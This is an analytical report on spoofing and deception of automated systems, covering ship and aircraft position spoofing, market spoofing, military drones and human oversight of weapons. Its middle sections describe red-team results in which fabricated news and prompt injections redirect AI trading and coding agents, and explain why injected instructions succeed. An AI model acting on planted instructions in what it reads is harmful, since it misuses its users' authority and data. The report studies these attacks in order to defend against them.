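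An accurate model doesn't protect against spoofed signals. Suppose a coastguard's model raises an alarm when a tanker comes within five miles of an undersea cable. If a tanker beside the cable falsely reports that it is 40 miles away, the model works correctly and still raises no alarm. Retraining wouldn't help, because the error is in the input.

| False input | What the system works out correctly | What goes wrong |
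|---|---|---|
| Position | The safest route from the reported position | The ship runs aground |
| Identity | Whether the reported ship is under sanctions | A sanctioned tanker passes as another ship |
| Command | How to carry out the instruction | A drone or software agent obeys the opponent |

### Ships and aircraft in the wrong place

In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its navigation system received false positions, and it was stuck for more than five weeks. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) found that the same pattern of false positions had already appeared at the same place in January 2025.

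Their evidence comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which larger ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. The position normally comes from satellite navigation, so a ship receiving spoofed signals broadcasts a false position to everyone who tracks it. The team analysed broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged a position as implausible if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or lay more than 5 kilometres from where the ship's earlier movement would have put it. They counted an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the positions in a half-hour window were implausible, then looked for places where many ships had episodes.

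The researchers found 31 hotspots, and at least 22 of them showed strong evidence of spoofing. The flagged episodes involved 2,663 ships, about 0.7 per cent of the total, and had a median length of 40 minutes. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, where nobody had reported spoofing, the method flagged no more than 1 per cent of vessels, so dense traffic alone doesn't seem to produce hotspots.

The number of ships affected is much less certain than the number of hotspots. In the Gulf of Mexico, 13 ships met the strict test in the peak month, but 1,196 had at least one implausible position. Raymaker and colleagues call their results a lower bound because the method misses short episodes and small displacements. They also can't identify who sent the signals, because AIS records only the position the ship's receiver calculated.

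Counts for aviation are larger but harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and that a separate workgroup estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. The second figure is higher even though it covers a far shorter period, so the two clearly measure different things. In June 2026, BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* reported hundreds of GPS disturbances in Latvian airspace, but "disturbances" can include both jamming and spoofing.

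In *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks tools to detect some interference, including spoofing, as it happens. The FAA can investigate incidents only after somebody reports them, and officials blamed its budget. Any count based on such reports will omit spoofing that nobody noticed. In one known case, near Dallas in 2022, false signals confused air traffic controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots fell back on ground-based navigation and radar guidance.

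Text messages are a weak point as well as positions. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that the messages exchanged by pilots, controllers and airlines have weak authentication. An attacker could, for example, send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of the report's recommendations.

### False identities at sea

A crew can be the victim of a false signal, as the MSC Antonia's was, or it can falsify its own ship's broadcasts. FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes sanctioned Russian oil tankers that appeared to be in two places at once. On 27 August 2026, a tanker named as the Pirop transmitted positions about 800 kilometres apart.

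A monitoring agency needs different checks for the two problems. Raymaker and colleagues look for many unrelated ships whose broadcasts go wrong together. The ships in a typical hotspot sailed under 30 different flags, so their owners are unlikely to have coordinated a deception. The method would miss a tanker like the Pirop because it excludes any ship whose broadcasts go wrong alone. To catch that tanker, the agency has to compare its broadcasts with evidence the crew doesn't control, such as radar or satellite pictures.

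The same applies to the closing-rate check on boats approaching a port. The check is useful if the port's own radar measures the speed, but if the figure comes from AIS, an attacker can broadcast a false, lower speed.

### Drones

A remotely controlled drone relies on navigation signals for its position and on a radio link for its operator's commands. The public evidence from Ukraine is mostly about navigation. Ukrainian electronic warfare units have sent Shahed drones off course by feeding them false positions, and some have strayed into Belarus.

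Official totals don't show how often this works. Ukraine's air force has reported drones "shot down or suppressed" as a single number, and suppression includes jamming. A drone that vanishes from radar may also have crashed or run out of fuel.

False commands would give an opponent more control over a drone than false position signals, because the opponent could fly it directly. There is little public evidence of false commands being used in combat. Even the best-known claim of a captured drone, Iran's seizure of an American RQ-170 in 2011, involves navigation signals rather than commands. An Iranian engineer attributed the capture to false GPS signals, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

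Signing commands is the usual way to protect the control link. MAVLink, an open protocol that many small drones use, supports signing but doesn't require it, so a buyer should ask whether the supplier has turned signing on. A drone that uses no outside signals avoids both kinds of spoofing, but its operator may be unable to call it back.

### One trader and many automated ones

Navinder Sarao traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the American stock market, from his parents' house in west London. The contract trades on a Chicago exchange that shows everyone the orders waiting to be filled. Many automated traders use those orders to predict where the price will go.

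The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, alleged in a 2015 complaint that Sarao used a program to display large sell orders that he intended to cancel. The orders made it look as if more people wanted to sell, so other traders lowered their prices and he profited from the movement. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which in American market law means bidding or offering with the intent to cancel. He admitted gains of at least $12.8 million, and a civil court order required him to pay more than $38 million. In January 2020, after he cooperated with prosecutors, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

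The exchange knew which account had placed every order, and the orders were real in that anyone could have traded against them until he cancelled them. But they falsely implied that he intended to trade, so proof of the sender's identity would not have protected the automated traders.

Sarao's part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 is still disputed. American share prices plunged within minutes that afternoon and then recovered most of the loss. The authorities alleged that his orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the visible sell orders for part of the day, and that the resulting imbalance contributed to the crash.

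Three things count against a larger role for Sarao. A joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2010 had already identified another trigger, a fund group's program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when automated firms traded the contracts rapidly among themselves. Sarao had also switched off his program shortly before the steepest fall. In a 2016 reconstruction of the day's trading, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash.

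False orders can weaken a market before it crashes, so the timing doesn't clear him completely. But the offences he admitted don't include causing the crash, and an assessor should not cite the case as proof that one person with a home computer brought down the market. The case does show that he profited for years by misleading automated traders.

### False headlines

Automated trading systems also use news as an input. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion within three minutes. Some American brokers now let customers connect AI agents that trade for them, and Wang and Saxena tested how such agents respond to invented news.

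The main test agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 American stocks. The simulated attacker could only post text where the agent would read it. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's decision, even if the agent didn't do what the attacker wanted. On average, fabricated news succeeded in 62 per cent of trials, and two short items succeeded every time on all 15 stocks. Attempts to give the agent new instructions succeeded in only 14 per cent.

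The trading agent's job is to act on news, so a false report about a company looks like information it should use, whereas an instruction to ignore its trading rules conflicts with that job. The agent responded more to surface signs of credibility than to evidence. Genuine breaking news has the same signs, so a filter that blocked reports with those signs would also block reports of real events.

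More capable models gave only limited protection. In a smaller test with five of the strongest attacks, the attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44 per cent against GPT-4o and 45 per cent against GPT-5. GPT-5 ignored a false report of an executive's arrest when it had no position in the stock, but often reversed its decision when it had one. Results also depended on how the researchers presented the false item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every item that carried a warning label, but an unlabelled item placed among ordinary headlines changed its decision 46 per cent of the time. A buyer should therefore ask whether a supplier's test marked the false items as suspicious.

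The financial damage is less clear. A successful attack led the agent to place orders worth about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power, but a single false item changed its average result by little more than $100. Wang and Saxena warn that one post could push many agents into the same trade at once, but their simulation replayed historical prices, so it couldn't show agents moving the market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google in 108 simulated market situations, half of them with an unsourced headline. When only the price changed, the models made different decisions, which gives some reason to doubt that all agents would make the same trade.

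### Instructions hidden in text

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent will mistake it for an instruction and act on it. The trading agent mostly resisted these attacks, probably because it could only buy, sell or hold. Agents that write code, browse the web or manage email have to follow a much wider range of instructions and can do more harm.

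*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why the problem is so hard to end by comparing it with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by telling the database which part of a request is the command and which part is data, so the database never runs the data.

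A language model has no such division. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach it as one stream of text, and it predicts what should come next from all of them. Developers can mark a passage as untrusted and train the model to ignore any instructions in it, but the model learns this as a tendency that nothing in its design enforces. A model also can't ignore outside text altogether, because a user who asks for a summary of an email needs the model to read it.

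The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. It advises defenders to focus on reducing the damage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Recent test results range from reassuring to alarming, depending on the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports a test run by the security company Gray Swan, which developed it with AI developers and with British and American government institutes. The test used 1,804 known attacks in 37 scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2 per cent for the strongest model from another developer and between 24 and 53 per cent for most of the rest.

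Those attacks were fixed in advance. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then used it to test the models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each one. The last two columns show the results after Anthropic added probes, which inspect incoming text for signs of an injected instruction.

| Attacker and model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
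|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because a real one would not know the exact task and would risk detection after many attempts. That is fair, but an opponent who targets one organisation for months may learn a lot about its tasks. An assessor can use the fixed test as a rough guide to opportunistic attacks and the trained attacker as a warning about determined ones.

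The Fable 5.1 results also show how one safeguard can weaken another. When a filter flags a request as possibly involving dangerous cyber or biological work, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model handled about 64 per cent of requests, and every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered succeeded. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests. A buyer who tests only the newest model may also miss the older one's weakness, even though users get answers from both.

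### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated signals | Forgeries by an outsider | Lies from a genuine sender, stolen accounts, jamming | New equipment and secure keys |
| Independent cross-checks | False data in one channel | Channels that depend on the same source | Time and a second source |
| Limited permissions | The worst consequences | The deception itself | A less useful system |
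| Human confirmation | Actions that a person can recognise as wrong | Actions that look routine | Delay and staff time |

*Authenticated signals* carry a code that only the genuine sender could have produced. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered them as a free operational service since July 2025 to anyone with a suitable receiver. Receivers can check that the navigation data came from Galileo, but this check alone can't stop an attacker from rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay, and it doesn't protect against jamming.

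Authentication also doesn't show whether a message is true. Sarao's orders came from a known account, the false report in 2013 came from the real Associated Press account, and a signed AIS message from the Pirop would still have given whatever position its crew chose. Authentication is most useful where the sender is trustworthy and the main danger is an impostor, as with satellites, drone operators and air traffic controllers. It is harder to apply to prompt injection, because an agent can check who sent an email but often has to read pages and messages from strangers.

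*Independent cross-checks* test the message itself. A ship's crew can compare the satellite position with radar, water depth and landmarks. But the alarm threshold has to suit the task. A 5-kilometre threshold is sensible for a worldwide survey but useless in a channel a few hundred metres wide.

As with sensors, the second source must be independent. In Wang and Saxena's trials, false news succeeded 74 per cent of the time when several agents debated a trade, and 9 per cent when separate analysts reported to one deciding agent. Even those analysts all read the same news feed, so the improvement came from how the system combined their views, not from corroboration. The researchers expect checks against separate feeds to work better but did not test them. Their earlier review of 15 academic trading systems found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other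 outlets.

*Limited permissions* reduce the harm when a deception succeeds, as some will. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports the agency's advice to treat a language model as a "confusable deputy", an assistant that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 agents. On average, it deceives one agent at a success rate of 0.1 per cent and 128 at 12.8 per cent. If the agents can only write drafts, those deceived will produce bad drafts. If they can read private files and send messages, one success may cause a serious leak. An organisation can often keep agents that read outside mail from accessing private files.

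Limits on trading work the same way. If the test agent could commit only 10 per cent of its buying power to one trade, a false headline could make it place an order of at most $2,000 instead of $16,000. In a test on five stocks, conservative trading rules also cut the attacks' average success rate to 28 per cent, from 70 per cent with aggressive rules. But they gave no protection for two stocks that the agent was already about to buy.

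*Human confirmation* is most useful for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, deletions and weapon releases, because frequent requests encourage automation bias. The reviewer also needs to see the actual details of the action, such as the recipient, the amount and the attached files. Ordinary software should display these details rather than the agent, because an agent that has accepted a false instruction may make the action sound routine.

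Confirmation through a second channel is stronger still. A pilot who receives an unexpected text message cancelling a clearance can call the controller by voice. Voice radio isn't authenticated either, but the attacker would have to imitate a controller convincingly and at the right moment. The real controller might also be listening on the same frequency.

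## Whether defence pushes decisions from people to machines

A pilot can confirm an order by voice only while the radio works. Jamming blocks the radio, and an attacker who can no longer control a drone remotely may build an autonomous one. Nobody can call such a drone back, so the defender's jamming may make the next attack harder to stop.

Autonomy covers both *steering* to a target that a person chose and *choosing* what to hit, and news reports often merge the two. According to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026), Tomahawk cruise missiles were already steering themselves in the 1980s by comparing a camera's view of the ground with stored pictures. People chose the targets, but nobody could redirect the early Tomahawks after launch, so a weapon can be impossible to call off even without AI.

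For each case, an assessor should therefore ask what the attack removed (a radio link, navigation, time or trust), which remedies existed, which one the defender chose, and who could still choose a target or abort a strike afterwards.

### Why front-line drones steer themselves

Pilots fly small first-person-view (FPV) drones by watching live video. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle, so the pilot loses contact with the drone just before it reaches the target.

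The usual AI remedy for jamming is last-mile navigation. The pilot finds and confirms the target on video from outside the jammed area, and software then holds the drone on course. A person still chooses the target and can abort until the link drops.

According to CSIS, most FPV missions succeeded 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and even highly skilled pilots typically reached only 30 to 50 per cent. With autonomous navigation, the rate rose to around 70 to 80 per cent. The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the success rate:

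1 / 0.12 ≈ 8 drones without the software

1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3 drones with it

This fits the study's report that crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But the rates are estimates from people who use or sell the technology, not results from a test in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without the software. A strike also counted if it landed within a "reasonable radius".

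The figures also suggest that jamming is only part of the reason for the software. Skilled pilots presumably faced much the same jamming as everyone else, yet hit their targets about three times as often. Software that replaces some of that skill is valuable to an army short of pilots, and soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day. CSIS also lists problems that would remain without jamming. Hills block radio signals, and the video can lag by two or three seconds, a long delay when the target is a moving truck.

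Cost also favours shifting decisions to machines. Even if the software and its computer doubled the price of a drone, one or two such drones would cost as much as two to four ordinary ones, well below the cost of eight or nine. Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and its commanders want to take people out of direct combat.

The change was still small in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features that year, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones its industry built.

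### From steering to choosing

A few drones went further in a Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut around mid-2024, according to InternetUA's summary of a New Scientist article. They lost contact with their operators after entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked without human approval. Toggweiler's article *Ukraine*, on the Swiss site Watson, reports that the trial killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck. The account comes from a developer, who says Ukraine has not adopted the method widely. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, which probably describes ordinary practice even if this trial was an exception.

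The best-documented Russian case is the cheap Molniya drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists think these drones worked alone because they carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the six or so that flew together sent no radio signals. The onboard computer also held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

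People chose the petrol station, and the drone then chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) makes the same distinction between this system and last-mile navigation, in which the operator has already selected the object.

The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside it, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The immediate failure was in steering, so the deaths are little evidence of how well the software chooses targets. But the drone had no abort, so nobody could have stopped it even if someone had seen people standing there.

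It is less clear that jamming caused this design. The drone's builders gave it no radio link to jam. They may have expected jamming, but a drone without a radio is also cheaper and harder to detect, and it needs no pilot. Molfar and AIN stress price, arguing that cheap weapons in large numbers let Russia give up human control and that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter to it. An attacker can accept that rate only if it cares little about what its weapons hit when they err.

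| Date | Development | Who chose the target | Who could abort after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut | The drone, inside an area people had set | Nobody, once contact ended |
| 2024 | Ukraine orders 10,000 drones with AI features | Normally the pilot | The pilot, until the link dropped |
| June 2025 | Ukrainian specialists find a Shahed with a camera and an AI computer | Unclear | An operator, if the link worked |
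| May to July 2026 | Russia tests Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia | People chose the site, the drone chose the object | Nobody |
| October 2026 | Reports that Geran-4 and Geran-5 navigate by terrain | People could still choose before launch | Nobody, unless the drone also had a radio link |

The last row is based on NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*, which describes a change in how the drones navigate. A reader who saw only "AI drone" in a headline could easily mistake this for a change in how they choose targets.

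### Kyiv

Jamming has worked in both directions in the struggle over Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, described the steps in a post on 3 December 2026, which Ukrinform summarised. Shahed drones originally used satellite navigation to reach their targets. After Ukraine built jammers to block it, Russia began to fly the drones by radio. Strikes on bridges, warehouses, petrol stations and businesses followed, in what Beskrestnov called a month of hell.

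The first round of jamming gave people more control, because Russia responded by using drones with a radio link and a camera. These drones were more accurate, and they let an operator pick a target in flight or turn away from it, whereas a drone that flies to satellite coordinates needs no one after launch.

Ukraine then hurriedly installed a second set of jammers to block the radio link. Beskrestnov says drones that lose contact can no longer determine their position and circle over the city and its suburbs searching for a signal, which gives air defence crews more time to shoot them down.

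Russia's latest remedy for jamming is Susanin, an optical navigation system that is unaffected because it works from pictures of the ground. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reports that Beskrestnov believes the system is still in field trials and not yet accurate.

On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* reports nine people killed, 47 injured, and damage to four apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes Beskrestnov saying that self-guiding drones were now hitting the city practically "at random".

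That phrase allows at least three explanations. The drones may have been choosing targets by themselves, as NV's report implies. They may have been steering towards targets people had chosen and missing because Susanin is inaccurate. Or they may have been lost. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) favours a version of the last explanation.

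Even the accounts of a drone's normal behaviour differ. In NV's version, a Shahed that loses remote guidance searches for a target until its fuel runs out, so it may be choosing one itself. NV also reports that Russia used a different program on 2 December. In Ukrinform's version of the next day's post, a jammed drone searches for a signal, which means it is waiting for instructions.

Poor steering seems the most likely explanation for most of the scatter. Beskrestnov calls Susanin imprecise and tells readers they can see the results, and strikes by a system built to recognise particular objects should cluster on those objects. But nobody has published an examination of the 2 December wreckage like the one from Zaporizhzhia. A list of target types in a recovered computer would be much better evidence than the pattern of damage.

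Whether operators could abort an attack is easier to judge. If the second set of jammers worked as Beskrestnov says, they stopped Russian operators from calling off any drone over the city, whichever explanation is right and whatever software the drone ran.

The raid may have had another motive. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that analysts think Russia's recent daytime attacks serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems. This is plausible, because a camera that compares the ground with stored pictures works best in good light, but the analysts are inferring Russia's intentions.

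Russia has options besides autonomy. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS* reports that the country is also developing its own satellite network, comparable to Starlink, which could give operators a new link to their drones. An expert quoted by UNN says that optical navigation can't be jammed but depends on databases of terrain pictures, which Russia has to collect and keep up to date.

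Ukraine still has reason to keep its jammers on. The month of radio-guided strikes shows what Russia could hit without them, and circling drones are easier to shoot down. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports a figure that Ukraine's commander-in-chief gave on 6 December, and jamming may explain some of that success. However, jamming probably moves some of the damage from the places Russia aims at to places nobody chose. To find out who is harmed as a result, an overseer should ask for the casualties per drone that got through, before and after each set of jammers was introduced, and the share of strikes that landed far from any likely target.

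The effects are easier to see further from the city. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a visit to a jamming unit near the Belarusian border. The unit's maps show Russian drones flying around its position after it set up its equipment. An attacker can therefore respond to jamming by changing route, and may not need smarter drones, although longer routes shorten a drone's effective range. The unit's officer also says that for a time it brought drones down with false commands, which is rare public evidence of that kind of spoofing in combat. Thomas Withington, an analyst whom Laichter and Moroziuk interviewed, expects every advantage in this contest to be temporary.

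### Remedies that keep a person in control

Fibre-optic drones are the clearest counter-example to the idea that jamming leads to autonomy. Each drone unrolls a thin optical fibre behind it as it flies, and video and commands travel along the fibre, so radio jamming can't block them. Russia used such drones in large numbers in its Kursk region from the second half of 2024, and Ukraine followed. The pilot has a clear picture until impact, so a person chooses the target, steers and can abort, often for longer than with a radio drone.

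The cable adds weight, can snag on trees, and limits the drone's range, typically to between 10 and 20 kilometres for early models. It can't connect an operator in Russia with a drone over Kyiv. Each cable drone also needs a trained pilot, so the cable prevents jamming but doesn't solve the shortage of people. Both armies kept developing AI guidance after cable drones became common, which is some evidence that jamming was never the only reason for it.

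It is also still normal for pilots to fly AI-equipped drones by hand. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reports that Ukrainian pilots fly manually, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. It adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, from October 2026, reports that Ukrainian officials say people still decide on lethal force. Officials have an incentive to say so, and Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. But Meduza also found that both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for the final approach to a target that an operator had chosen.

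In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) likewise writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. She thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years, and worries that military incentives will push aside human judgements about proportionate force and civilians.

In air defence, faster targets have led some manufacturers to automate parts of an interception, but people still fly ordinary interceptor drones. An interceptor that picks the wrong target is usually less dangerous than an attack drone that does, because few civilian aircraft are over Kyiv during a raid. It could still hit a friendly aircraft, however.

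| What the attack removes | Remedy that keeps a person choosing | Remedy that gives the choice to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link, short range | Fibre-optic cable, or homing on a target the pilot confirmed | A drone that searches an area alone |
| Radio link, long range | A new satellite link, or a fixed target set before launch | A drone that picks an object on arrival |
| Satellite navigation | Radio piloting, or terrain matching to a fixed target | None needed, since this is a steering problem |
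| Time | More crews, earlier warning, approval of a whole group of targets | Automatic engagement |
| Trust in the machine's data | A human check with independent evidence | Another model that checks the first |

An organisation that buys a system for the middle column should find out what the system does when the remedy fails. A drone may return, land, circle, continue to the last target a person chose, or search for its own target. That setting can determine how much autonomy the system has in practice, however the seller describes it.

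### When an attack removes trust

Deception and poisoning tend to push decisions towards people. An officer who has just fired on a plywood howitzer has less reason to accept the system's next label without checking it. Chinese military writers have drawn this conclusion from their own plans for attacking AI, and they want commanders to train in recognising and overruling manipulated recommendations from their own systems. Such training might have saved some of the guns that Blue lost at Zhurihe after firing on dummies.

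The writings don't establish how often Chinese officers train this way, or whether a junior officer who overruled the machine and turned out to be wrong would be penalised for it.

More overruling is not always better. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, each of them to fire or not to fire, and 10 are wrong. An officer who overrules 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones leaves this many errors:

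(0.2 × 10) + (0.1 × 90) = 2 + 9 = 11

The officer has caught most of the machine's mistakes and still done slightly worse than the machine alone. Now suppose an opponent's decoys raise the number of wrong recommendations to 40. With the same habits, the officer leaves

(0.2 × 40) + (0.1 × 60) = 8 + 6 = 14

errors instead of 40. A human check that is useless on a quiet day can therefore be very valuable during a deception, provided the officer can still tell right from wrong recommendations. Exercises should measure both rates, because a course that merely teaches suspicion would raise both.

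Deception can also be a reason to use more AI. CSIS reports that target-recognition software helps Ukrainian crews see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, though engineers have to keep retraining it. If a decoy fools people more easily than it fools software, sending every doubtful case to a person will not help much.

A human check also requires a radio link, so that the drone can send someone a picture of a doubtful target. A force that removes the radio from its drones to counter jamming therefore loses the usual protection against deception. The safest response for such a drone is not to attack when a target is doubtful, and a buyer can require this in the design.

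### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The argument for keeping people in charge depends on the assumption that they notice when the machine is wrong. That assumption held up poorly with the American Patriot air defence system in the 2003 Iraq war.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the aircraft's identification signal was not working. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

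A person approved that launch, so the weapon was not fully autonomous. The crew had the authority to refuse but little independent information and almost no time.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. People thought the decision to fire was still theirs, but they had already handed it to the system. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar because he believed an enemy radar had locked on to him, but no one was killed.

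The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in 2005. Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything the radars detected was friendly. With that many flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur during the war, and crews trained to expect missiles were poorly prepared to catch it. The board recommended more human oversight and control.

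People can also be wrong when the machine is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. Automation bias doesn't explain that error, and a fully automatic altitude reading would have been more accurate. But the system couldn't tell an airliner from a fighter with certainty either, so its accuracy about altitude doesn't mean the ship should have fired automatically.

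Experiments help to separate these causes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a supposed AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how good the adviser was said to be also affected how much people relied on the advice.

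This implies that a short introductory course might turn an organisation's sceptics into people who trust AI too much. The study did not test this possibility, because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not put anyone through a course. Its participants were also members of the public, and soldiers might respond differently because they have comrades to protect and commanders to answer to.

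A later study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), found a stronger effect. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of the pictures without its mark and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their minds. They did so in most of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

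The pictures appeared so briefly that participants could reasonably doubt themselves and defer to an adviser who might have seen more. An officer with 30 seconds and a blurred thermal image is in the same position. Neither study shows how a particular trained crew will perform, but they give good reason not to count the crew as a safeguard until someone has tested it with a mix of right and wrong advice.

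The design of the job can undermine even a capable reviewer. In a 2025 study summarised by Molfar and AIN, the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI warns that an operator who receives recommendations too fast to check may end up merely pressing a button. A decision support system then works much like an autonomous weapon, while the law still treats the person as the one who decided. Molfar and AIN also summarise research by the UN's disarmament institute, which finds that control depends on the interface, training, task difficulty and time available, as well as on a button that cancels an attack.

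### The rules

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

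The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or saturation attacks while an operator supervises and can step in. Such attacks leave operators the least time, and the Patriot cases suggest that supervision is weakest then. The directive also bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves when communications fail. Under that rule, a jammed drone may still continue to a target that an operator has chosen.

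Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS published its study in March 2025. The Ukrainian military called many systems "autonomous" that were only uncrewed, which makes official assurances about autonomy harder to interpret.

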